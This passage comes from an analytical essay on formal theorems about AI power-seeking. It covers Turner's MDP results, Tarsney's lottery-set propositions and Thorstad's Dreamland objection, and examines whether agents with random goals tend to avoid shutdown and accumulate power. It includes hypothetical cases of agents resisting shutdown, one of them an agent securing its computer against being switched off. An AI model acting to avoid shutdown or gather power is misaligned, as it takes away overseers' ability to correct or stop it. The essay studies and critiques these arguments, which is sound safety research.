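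We can shuffle a probability distribution over reward functions in the same way, by changing which state gets which rewards. Let f1 and f2 be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states. Turner and colleagues count f1 as at least as great as f2 "for most" distributions if, for every distribution D under consideration,

|{D′ in the orbit of D : f1(D′) > f2(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f1(D′) < f2(D′)}|

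The vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. In every orbit, the first side must be greater than the second for at least as many members as it is smaller, and members with a tie are not counted. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half of the members without a tie, and the condition also holds if every member has a tie.

The proofs rely on swapping rewards. Suppose shutting down is strictly better than staying on under some reward function, and swap the rewards of Off and Chess. The machine can now get Off's old reward by staying in Chess, while Off has only the lower reward that Chess had before, so staying on is strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each member of the orbit that favours shutting down has its own partner that favours staying on, and the first group cannot outnumber the second. This argument works at any discount rate above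 zero and does not require counting either group.

If a distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform rewards do, then shuffling the states leaves it unchanged, and it is the only member of its orbit. The inequality must therefore hold for that distribution, so staying on is at least as likely to be optimal for the machine as shutting down.

For other distributions, the result is weaker than it may sound. In the earlier example, the developers prefer machines that shut down willingly, so 60% of their machines rank Off first, 20% rank chess first and 20% rank Go first. If we again leave out Start, the orbit of this distribution has three members, because any of the three states can be the one that 60% of machines rank first. A far-sighted machine with a goal drawn from these distributions would stay on with probability 40%, 80% and 80% respectively. Staying on is more likely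 than shutting down under two of the three distributions, as the theory requires, but not under the developers' actual distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they weight every member of an orbit equally, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### Why keeping options open tends to be optimal

The first main result is that states with more options tend to have more POWER. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every undominated visit distribution available from state s′ into one available from state s. The options at s then contain a copy of the options at s′, and s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of reward functions, at every discount rate. The rewards must be bounded so that the averages exist. Swapping Off and Chess turns "remain in Off" into "remain in Chess", so the result applies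 to those two states. Because Chess also gives access to Go, it is false that Off has at least as much POWER as Chess for most distributions at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

The second result compares two actions, a and a′. Suppose the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. Then, for most distributions over reward functions and at every discount rate, a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, provided the agent can reach the states they lead to only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action, now. For most distributions over reward functions, a is also at least as POWER-seeking as a′, provided the agent can't return to its present state after a′. Both conditions hold when a is staying on and a′ is shutting down. Turner and colleagues also give the example of an agent moving through a room with a vase. Their result suggests that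 the agent will tend not to break the vase straight away, since that would only reduce its options.

Each of these comparisons covers only two alternatives. Suppose most members of an orbit give the second of three rooms more POWER than the first, and most give the third more than the second. The two majorities need not contain the same members, so it does not follow that most members rank all three rooms in that order.

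The two results also do not imply that agents will generally head for the states with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds. The state with more POWER gives access to every long-run outcome that the other does, and more, but for most goals it is a detour. Similarly, a medical degree may open more careers than a cookery course, but most people with a career in mind would lose time by getting a medical degree. POWER averages how well the agent can do over all goals, whereas the count of reward functions ignores how much is gained or lost under each one. The counterexample helps answer critics of the thesis, who often suspect that power is useful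 by definition, because it shows that whether an action that seeks POWER is also optimal for most goals depends on the environment.

### Average reward and shutdown

Turner and colleagues say the conditions of these two results are hard to satisfy, because timing matters. Suppose the machine has to warm up for one step before it can play. No relabelling turns "Off from the next step onwards" into "one step of warming up, then chess for ever", so the second result no longer applies. But a single step makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its average reward over an infinite future. Its discount rate is in effect 1, and only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters.

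They prove a more widely applicable theorem for this case. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, and the undominated patterns outside these two sets share no states with them. Then, for most distributions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the first set as in the second. It follows that if an agent can reach two or more states in which it could remain, then for any one of them, most distributions make ending up elsewhere at least as likely to be optimal as ending up there. With three or more such states, the reverse claim is false.

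This corollary concerns where agents end up, so they may still pass through other states. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay in that exact spot forever, but it may well cross it. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, however, the agent can never leave it, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must avoid shutdown altogether. They conclude that in many such environments, agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid being shut down.

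They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In their example position, moving left means immediate death and a "game over" state that never changes, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal not to go left, even though most look nothing like the game's normal score.

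The theorem suits environments with a regular structure. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, for example, its long-run patterns divide into three similar sets. Irregular chance events are harder to accommodate. In the earlier version of the chess machine, the owner picked chess with probability 0.7 and Go with probability 0.3. If the machine then has to keep playing the chosen game for ever, staying on gives it a lottery between two outcomes instead of a choice. No relabelling of states turns the certainty of Off into that lottery, so the theorem does not apply. With independent uniform rewards, staying on is optimal for exactly half of reward functions. Some orbits favour shutdown. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 and every other state has a reward of 1. If the state with 0 is Off, the machine should stay on. If it is Chess or Go, the machine should shut down, and if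 it is Start, it makes no difference. Shutdown is therefore better in two cases and staying on in only one. The theorems count only options that the agent itself can choose between, so choices that remain with the machine's owner do not add to its options.

Agents that care only about average reward also differ slightly from agents that are merely very far-sighted. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a similar result holds for which actions are optimal.

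### What they proved and what they conjectured

The theorems fill in most of the template for a precise version of the thesis. The goals are reward functions over states. The situations are finite MDPs with the right kind of symmetry, in which the agent always knows what state it is in, and the choice rule is to follow an optimal policy. The measure weights the members of each orbit equally. The set of actions contains those that preserve at least a copy of the options available under the alternative. If we ignore ties, d is 1/2, well short of Bostrom's "almost any". The template also requires a reason to think that the goals of real systems resemble a draw from the measure, and the theorems do not provide one.

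Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks involve hidden information, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also recognise that designers don't pick reward functions at random and usually try to specify a good one, but they suggest that it may be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but a count of an orbit's members does not show how hard it is to find a particular one, because a rare member can still be easy to find if designers know how to specify it.

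The claim most relevant to catastrophic risk is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues say they are "extrapolating" when they propose that optimal policies with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The theorems cannot support this directly, because the model contains only one agent. Any other agent would be part of the rule that determines the next state, and the definition of POWER does not measure what happens to it. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Thorstad calls the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources "somewhat terse", and avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity.

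### The stronger count, and Turner's second thoughts

The 2021 paper left open whether the tendency is stronger when many permutations, rather than just one, turn reward functions that favour one side into ones that favour the other. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that it is, under certain conditions. Suppose each of n permutations turns every reward function in an orbit that favours outcome set A into one that favours outcome set B. If the resulting reward functions are all distinct and all belong to the set of goals under consideration, then at least n times as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A.

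For the far-sighted machine, we can swap the reward of Off with that of either Chess or Go, so n is 2. In every orbit, at least twice as many members favour staying on as favour shutting down. If there are k states in which the machine can stay on, the ratio is at least k to 1. Leaving ties aside, at least k/(k + 1) of the members of every orbit therefore favour staying on. This bound does not require rewards to be independent and uniform.

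The guarantee is weaker for an impatient machine. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose Off has a reward of 1, Chess 0.2 and Go 0.8, so the machine should shut down. If we swap the rewards of Off and Go, staying on is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 after rescaling, less than the 0.8 from Off. Only the swap with Chess makes staying on better, so the theorem guarantees no more than that staying on is better under at least as many permutations as shutting down is. The theorem also requires the permuted goals to belong to the set under consideration, so if we rule out some of them as implausible, n may fall, or there may be no guarantee at all.

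Turner and Tadepalli also extend the count to agents that do not act optimally, including some that choose at random.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that he had proved instrumental convergence under reasonably broad conditions. He also predicted, without claiming to have proved it, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction is far stronger than the proved result. It concerns how much power an agent would seek in a world with other agents, which the theorems do not model.

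Turner later came to doubt that the results for optimal policies were of much use. In May 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post in which he had presented the stronger count for optimal policies. He still considered the post beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses rewards to calculate how to adjust a neural network. A network that has received high rewards may have learned to pursue something else, or nothing that we could usefully call a goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote, where they admitted using the term "reward function" somewhat loosely.

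This criticism does not affect the mathematics, because the theorems do not depend on where the numbers in R come from. If R were the utility function an agent plans with, whatever rewards it received in training, the same counts would hold for that function's orbit. But to apply the theorems to a trained system, we would have to know that it has such a function and plans well with it. We would also need some idea of which members of the orbit training is likely to produce.

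## Comparing sets of options: Tarsney's theorems

If the machine's owner picks the game at random, staying on is a gamble, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not cover this case. Tarsney deals with gambles directly by comparing the lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that an agent can bring about from each position. He asks whether an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose the position that offers the wider range of lotteries.

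### From decision trees to sets of lotteries

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. There are at least three possible outcomes, and every path ends in one of them after a finite number of steps. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choice points, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces one lottery over outcomes, so every point in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent can still bring about.

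If the machine shuts down, this set contains only one lottery, Off for certain. If it stays on and its owner picks the game, the set again contains one lottery, 70% chess and 30% Go. If the machine picks the game itself, it can have chess for certain, Go for certain, or any mixture of the two. If it can also shut itself down later, it can bring about any lottery over the three outcomes.

We can draw these sets in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. A point closer to a corner gives that outcome a higher probability. Shutting down gives the machine one corner, picking the game gives it the edge between chess and Go, and picking the game with the option of a later shutdown gives it the whole triangle. Because agents can randomise, these sets are always convex, which means that a set containing two lotteries also contains every mixture of them.

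An agent that maximises expected utility, and is certain it will continue to do so, values a position at the expected utility of the best lottery available there. We can therefore predict its choice between two positions from just its utility function and the set of lotteries available at each.

In this framework, utility depends on the final outcome, with no rewards for each step and no discount rate. An outcome can describe a whole history, so an agent may care about the order of events in ways that a sum of rewards for states cannot express. But the framework requires the tree to be finite and the agent to be certain that its utilities will not change.

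### Ignorance about an agent's goals

Tarsney's random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. He chose these conditions to express complete ignorance of what the agent wants, except that it wants something.

The distribution must be symmetric, so that any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. A machine that gives 0.9 to Off, 0.5 to chess and 0.1 to Go is then as likely as one that gives 0.9 to Go, 0.5 to Off and 0.1 to chess. Turner and colleagues made claims about most rearrangements of a distribution, whereas Tarsney considers only distributions that shuffling leaves unchanged, so he can make claims about each of them. His results do not cover the developers whose machines rank Off first 60% of the time, and anyone who knew about those developers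 would not be ignorant in his sense.

The distribution must also be regular, meaning that it rules out no region of possible goals. Tarsney scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so with three outcomes, each utility function is a point in a cube. Every part of the cube with nonzero volume must have nonzero probability. That probability can be tiny, so a distribution may put 99% of its weight on one narrow type of goal as long as it spreads the remaining 1% over the whole cube.

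Finally, the distribution must be almost surely non-uniform, meaning that it gives probability zero to agents that value every outcome equally. Such an agent would in effect have no goals, and Tarsney doubts that it would count as an agent. He does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or evenly spread, because ignorance alone would not justify those assumptions.

### Three strengths of convergence and four kinds of power

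A ranking of positions can be a convergent goal in three senses, all defined by how a random agent chooses between two positions. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is never more likely to choose a position that ranks no higher than the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform.

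Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and he gives four precise definitions of when one range is wider than another. Two of them use the interior of a set. A lottery lies in the interior if the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other without leaving the set.

| Relation | A position gives more power than another if | Strongest convergence claimed |
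|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | its set contains all of the other's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | all of the other's lotteries lie in the interior of its set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | its set contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and at least one more lottery | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries lies in the interior of its set | Strict |

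### Inclusion, and how little "more likely" can mean

Inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 1). Suppose the larger set contains a lottery that the smaller one lacks. Because the smaller set is convex, we can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than three outcomes) with that lottery on one side and the smaller set on the other. The line corresponds to a utility function under which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The same is true under slightly different utility functions, so there is a whole region of them, and by regularity that region has positive probability. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, since the larger one contains everything in it.

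When the machine can shut itself down later, staying on gives it more power by inclusion. A machine that likes one of the games best strictly prefers to stay on. A machine that likes Off best is indifferent, because it can turn itself off afterwards, so it chooses either option with probability 1/2. Ignoring machines with tied favourites, the probability of staying on is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

If the larger set is strictly better under a share q of utility functions, and the agent breaks ties at random, it will choose the larger set with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. Proposition 1 guarantees only that q is above zero. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about any of 49 outcomes with certainty, and a second allows the same 49 plus a fiftieth. Only an agent whose favourite is the fiftieth outcome has a reason to prefer the second position. If there are no ties for favourite,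 symmetry makes q equal to 1/50, so the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 51%.

Of those 51 percentage points, 49 come from indifferent agents that happened to choose the larger set and would switch to the smaller one if the larger had any drawback. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI agent would be more than enough to worry about. I would worry if half of such agents wanted power, but the figure could be 51% even if only 2% of them wanted it. When power has a drawback, the relevant number is at most q.

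### Interiority and the price of power

Under Proposition 2, interiority is absolutely convergent. An agent can take the best lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. If the original lottery lies in the interior of the larger set, the improved one is still in that set. The agent therefore strictly prefers the larger set, unless it values all outcomes equally.

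This argument works for each utility function separately, so it needs neither a measure over goals nor the conditions of symmetry and regularity. In the template for a precise thesis, d is zero. The difficulty is now in the class of situations, E, because we need to know how often agents face choices of this kind.

For example, suppose that an agent in the weaker position faces three equally likely outcomes, and that in the stronger position it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. If the agent's utilities for the outcomes are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 in the stronger position and 0.40 in the weaker one. If a failed attempt to reach the stronger position would leave the agent with its worst outcome, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the probability of failure is below 0.05/0.45, or about 11%.

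Other agents would accept different risks. An agent that values a single outcome and is indifferent between the rest would accept a chance of failure up to about 17%. One that dislikes a single outcome and is equally happy with the other two would accept up to about 5%. So every agent with any preference would run some risk in this case. But if the gain in power were smaller, the acceptable risks would shrink, and Proposition 2 sets no minimum. The most useful calculation here would be how likely a random agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Tarsney left that calculation for future work.

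Interiority is also a demanding condition. Every lottery in the weaker position must give every outcome some chance, because a lottery that rules an outcome out lies on the edge of the triangle. So if shutdown makes Off certain, no position can beat it by interiority. This is the right result, because a machine that prefers Off to every other outcome loses nothing by shutting down.

The agents in these theorems also care only about outcomes. Tarsney acknowledges that an AI agent might be averse to seeking power, whatever it led to, and that no goal would then be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weaker forms of convergence might survive, because someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power-seeking as likely as an aversion. This seems reasonable under complete ignorance, but developers may deliberately train systems to have the aversion.

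### Survival, information and resources

With some idealisation, several of Bostrom's convergent values are special cases of these results. For example, a destroyed agent can no longer act, so only one lottery is available to it. Tarsney supposes that if the agent survived, it could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Its options if it survives would then include its only option if destroyed, so survival gives it at least as much power as destruction, and more if it can do anything else that matters.

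The supposition is not always true. People may treat a machine that is on but idle differently from one that no longer exists, for instance by guarding it. And if the outcomes include whether the machine is on, as they do in the chess example, idling alone does not reproduce the result of shutdown. The machine would also need to be able to switch itself off later.

Tarsney adds that survival will typically be superior by interiority too. This requires much more, because the agent must be able to influence everything an agent might care about. Suppose some outcomes differ only in whether a distant star explodes. An agent that cares only about the star has the same expected utility whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer survival. The modeller can leave the star out of the list of outcomes, but then the result no longer covers agents that care about it.

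Information works in a similar way. Suppose the machine must open one of two doors, with chess behind one and Go behind the other, and considers both arrangements equally likely. If it opens either door at once, it faces a 50/50 lottery. If it can look through the keyholes first, it can have either game for certain, or still have the 50/50 lottery by ignoring what it sees. Looking therefore never removes a lottery from the set. This is closely related to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. Tarsney's treatment of information also covers cognitive improvements that help an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. The argument treats information as free, which it rarely if ever is.

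Money, energy and computing power might increase power by interiority, if they make an agent more effective whatever its goal. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous, because it requires the strong assumption that a resource helps with every possible end. For example, an agent that wanted to own nothing would benefit from money only if the money let it get closer to owning nothing than it otherwise could.

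Tarsney's framework does not cover one of Bostrom's values, preserving one's present goals, because Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward, and Semler 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

### Relabelled outcomes

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank an agent's actual options. Tarsney concedes this but thinks the results may still approximately describe some real choices. Gallow sees a further trade-off for agents with random desires. An act that leaves more choices for later belongs to more plans, but those plans leave more to chance.

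To rank more positions, Tarsney lets us relabel outcomes before we compare. In the version where the machine cannot turn itself off later, it cannot reach Off for certain by staying on. But if we swap the labels of Off and chess, Off for certain becomes chess for certain, which the machine can reach by staying on. Staying on therefore gives it more power by permuted inclusion. The idea is that if we want to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, its power should not depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about.

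Under Proposition 3, this relation is weakly but not strictly convergent. Tarsney argues that a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as to prefer the copy, because the agent's utility function comes from a symmetric distribution. Adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive.

The relation is not strictly convergent. Suppose one position offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) over three outcomes, and a second position offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of these, so the second position gives more power. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on the first two outcomes. It will choose the first position if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second position if it prefers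 the second to the first. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not make the more powerful position more likely to be chosen.

Unfortunately, Tarsney's argument for weak convergence is valid only for some relabellings. Consider two lotteries:

| | Off | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Lottery B | 20% | 50% | 30% |

B is a relabelled copy of A, in which Off's probability has moved to chess, chess's to Go, and Go's to Off. Suppose that each agent values just one outcome, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values. Agents that value Off choose A, and agents that value chess or Go choose B, so an agent chooses B with probability two thirds. This distribution is symmetric but not regular. Mixing in 1% of agents with utilities spread evenly over the whole cube makes it regular, and the probability of choosing B is still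 nearly two thirds. Since each lottery is a relabelled copy of the other, weak convergence would require that probability to be exactly one half.

The argument fails because the relabelling moves the outcomes round in a circle. If we apply it again to B, we get a third lottery, C, with 30% for Off, 20% for chess and 50% for Go. Symmetry guarantees that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C with equal probability, but not that A beats B as often as B beats A. When a relabelling only swaps pairs of outcomes, applying it twice returns us to the original lottery, so the two lotteries must beat each other equally often. Thorstad notes that the definition of a "copy" in Turner and colleagues' model allows only such swaps. Tarsney's propositions about relabelled sets need the same restriction.

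According to Proposition 4, permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The same example also refutes this if we allow circular relabellings. Suppose the stronger position offers A and small adjustments to it in every direction, so the agent can raise any one probability by up to two percentage points. A is a relabelled copy of B, and it lies in the interior of the stronger position's set. Agents that value only chess get at most 32% there, compared with 50% from B, and agents that value only Go get at most 22%, compared with 30%. Two thirds of these single-minded agents therefore choose the position that supposedly gives less power.

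The proof of strict convergence works with swaps only. Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer the smaller set or its copy. If we gradually change a utility function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the copy, we pass through a point where the two are equally good. At that point, the larger set is strictly better than both, because it contains the copy in its interior. Just before that point, the utility function still favours the smaller set over its copy, but favours the larger set over both. By regularity, agents with such utility functions have positive probability, so an agent is strictly more likely to prefer the larger set to the smaller one than the reverse.

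To show that convergence is not absolute, Tarsney uses four outcomes. One position lets the agent choose either the first or the second outcome for certain, and the other offers a 50/50 lottery between the third and fourth. He notes that an agent might prefer either of the last two outcomes to either of the first two. However, mixtures of two outcomes form a line, and a line has no interior in the space of lotteries over four outcomes, so permuted interiority does not rank these positions. We could count the points between the ends of the line as its interior, but then Proposition 2 would fail for agents indifferent between the first two outcomes who care only about the others.

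A different example does support the claim. Suppose the stronger position offers the first of three outcomes for certain, a 70/30 lottery between the first and second, or a 70/30 lottery between the first and third. The weaker position offers only the lottery (10%, 10%, 80%). Swapping the first and third outcomes gives (80%, 10%, 10%), which lies in the interior of the stronger position's set. But an agent that values only the third outcome has at most a 30% chance of getting it in the stronger position and an 80% chance in the weaker one. Agents with similar preferences make the same choice, and regularity assigns them positive probability.

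Nobody appears to have published a reply to these theorems. Thorstad's 2026 critique concerns the model of Turner and colleagues.

### Why no complete ranking by power will work

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. The original choice between shutdown and letting the owner pick the game is one of them, since neither Off for certain nor the 70/30 lottery is a relabelled copy of the other. By Proposition 5, no numerical measure of power can both rank every position and predict what random agents will choose.

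In Tarsney's proof, an agent chooses between two positions. In one, it can remove any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can boost any single outcome, making it three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, removing one gives each of the others a probability of 1/3, while boosting one gives it a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three, while a hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three.

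| Agent | Expected utility of removal | Expected utility of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If 99% of agents are easily pleased and the other 1% have utilities spread evenly over every possibility, at least 99% will choose removal. If 99% are hard to please instead, at least 99% will choose boosting. Both distributions can be symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. Any complete ranking must put one of these two positions at least as high as the other, but under one of the distributions an agent is far more likely to choose the other position.

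One measure that Tarsney considers finds the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then averages these maximums over all the sets. In this case, the average over all sixteen sets, including the empty one, is 31/48 for both positions. Removal gives a maximum of 1/3 for single outcomes, 2/3 for pairs and 1 for sets of three, while boosting gives 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. There are four single outcomes and four sets of three, so the differences cancel.

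Removal is better for an agent if its two middle utilities add up to more than its highest and lowest utilities do, and boosting is better if they add up to less. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, these two cases are equally likely, because subtracting every utility from 1 turns one case into the other. Other distributions could make either removal or boosting better for most agents.

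The example also shows how much the guarantee in Proposition 1 can vary. Suppose a third position lets the agent choose between removal and boosting, and so gives more power by inclusion than removal alone. If 99% of agents are easily pleased, almost everyone is indifferent, and the third position wins only slightly more than half the time. It wins more than 99% of the time if 99% of agents are hard to please.

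Tarsney concludes that any definition of power based on first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict which positions agents choose. To do better, we would need to know something about how the agents get their goals. He thinks the gaps matter less for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which ranks above most alternatives.

Complete numerical measures of power are possible for other purposes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, construct one as part of an objective that would lead AI systems to preserve human power. They treat a goal as a set of states and estimate how likely a person would be to attain each goal, with a discount for delay. They then apply an exponent greater than 1 (they suggest 2) to each of these numbers, add up the results, and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain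 any one of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power.

To get this formula, Heitzig and Potham need axioms that go well beyond ignorance about goals. One is a preference for reliability, under which a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The measure also depends on which goals we include. If we ignore discounting and count only the four single outcomes as goals, boosting gives more power than removal, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 is greater than 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.44. If we count every non-empty set of outcomes as a goal, removal gives more power, totaling about 8.1 against 7.4. These results do not conflict with Proposition 5, because Heitzig and Potham do not claim that agents with random goals will tend to choose whichever position scores higher.

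## How the choice of measure changes the result

Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, and Tarsney's random agent is as likely to have one rearrangement as another. Both rules resemble the principle of indifference, the old idea in probability that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Most people use it when they give each face of an unfamiliar die a probability of 1/6. The principle has a well-known difficulty when applied to goals.

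### Indifference and the division of outcomes

The probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know nothing about what a machine wants, so we treat each possible outcome as equally likely to be its favorite. If we list the outcomes as "off" and "on", the probability that it likes being off best is 1/2. If we list them as off, chess and Go, the probability falls to 1/3, and if we then split chess into a fast and a slow version, it falls to 1/4. The probability changes even though we have learned nothing about what the machine wants. A die has six faces that are physically alike, but we have no comparable basis for deciding how many outcomes a machine has to choose from.

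Quantities that vary continuously raise the same problem. A factory cuts square tiles with sides of up to 2 metres, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, half the tiles have sides shorter than 1 metre. Those same tiles have areas below 1 square metre, out of a maximum of 4, so if every area is equally likely, only a quarter of the tiles are that small.

The same problem arises with strengths of preference as with the tiles. Suppose a machine ranks playing Go first, being off second and playing chess last, with utilities of 1, u and 0. If it stays on, its owner will pick Go with probability 0.3 and chess otherwise, so it should stay on when u is below 0.3. If every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, 30% of such machines stay on. If every value of u² is equally likely instead, only 9% do. The first assumption still needs evidence, even though it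 looks more natural.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Describing each outcome in so much detail that nobody could divide it further may not avoid the problem, because there may be infinitely many such outcomes. A history can go on indefinitely, and matter can be in any of a continuous range of positions. We cannot give equal probabilities to the items on an infinite list, because the total would exceed 1 if each probability were positive and, under the usual rules, would be zero if each were zero.

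If there are infinitely many outcomes in which the machine is on and infinitely many in which it is off, the share of "on" outcomes in a growing list depends on the order in which we add them. If we alternate between "on" and "off" outcomes, the share approaches one half as the list grows. If we add two "on" outcomes for each "off" outcome, it approaches two thirds, even though both methods would eventually include every outcome.

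We can still draw a separate random utility between 0 and 1 for each item on an infinite list. But then any infinite set of outcomes is almost certain to contain utilities as close to 1 as we like. If staying on and shutting down each lead to infinitely many outcomes that the agent can choose between, it can get arbitrarily close to 1 either way, so comparing the best achievable utilities doesn't show which option it would prefer.

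The problem is worse with a continuum of outcomes, because even nearly identical outcomes would have unrelated utilities, and the resulting function would generally be too erratic for expected utilities to exist. An obvious remedy is to have utility vary smoothly, so that nearby outcomes have similar values. The modeller then has to specify which outcomes are near each other and how quickly utility can change between them, and indifference does not determine either.

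### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the power-seeking theorems depend on how we divide outcomes. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but in which it can move from any state to any other. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favoured staying on then implies that, for most distributions over reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

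Suppose a far-sighted machine can end up in any of three ordinary outcomes or nine dream states. If the values of all twelve are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Dreamland is optimal for 75% of goals. The same reasoning gave k/(k + 1) as the share of reward functions for which staying on is optimal. If the machine instead values all the dream states equally, only four independent values remain, and Dreamland is optimal for 25% of goals. If the dream states form three groups, with one independent value for each group, the figure is 50%.

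Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two responses, and thinks both create problems for them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second response. But if replacing one shutdown state with a large network makes little difference to what agents do, we cannot infer much from the original model's use of a single shutdown state.

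The first response is not quite as reassuring as he suggests. If 75% of goals favour Dreamland, 25% do not, and Dreamland would need 297 dream states to outweigh three ordinary outcomes by 99 to 1. The response also holds only if the agent must enter Dreamland now or never. If it could enter later, staying out would keep all the dream states available, and a far-sighted agent would lose nothing by waiting. It might use the time to make sure that nobody could switch off the computer on which it planned to dream.

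The second response is more plausible, and it leaves the theorem true. In one distribution, the nine dream states share one value and each of the three ordinary outcomes has its own. The orbit of this distribution contains 220 distributions, one for each choice of the nine states, out of twelve, that share a value. Dreamland is more likely than the ordinary outcomes to contain an optimal state under 192 of them, which is the majority the theorem requires, and less likely under the other 28. But the original distribution is one of the 28, and it is the only one of the 220 in which the states sharing a value are exactly those that resemble each other.

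This is a problem for the original argument, since a state no longer counts simply because it appears in the model. We have to ask how many outcomes on each side an agent would value differently. A defender can reasonably say that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, whereas a machine free to act could do very different things with the world. But this is a claim about what agents will care about, and the symmetries of the environment do not support it.

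How similar two outcomes are also depends on the agent's goal. A machine that wants only to win at chess might value many different arrangements of a laboratory equally, while one that cares how many sheep it has counted could strongly prefer one dream state to another. Choosing a measure that correlates the values of similar outcomes therefore requires a view about which differences matter to most agents. Gallow's results face a version of this objection too, because he assumes that how much an agent values one possible world is probabilistically independent of how much it values another.

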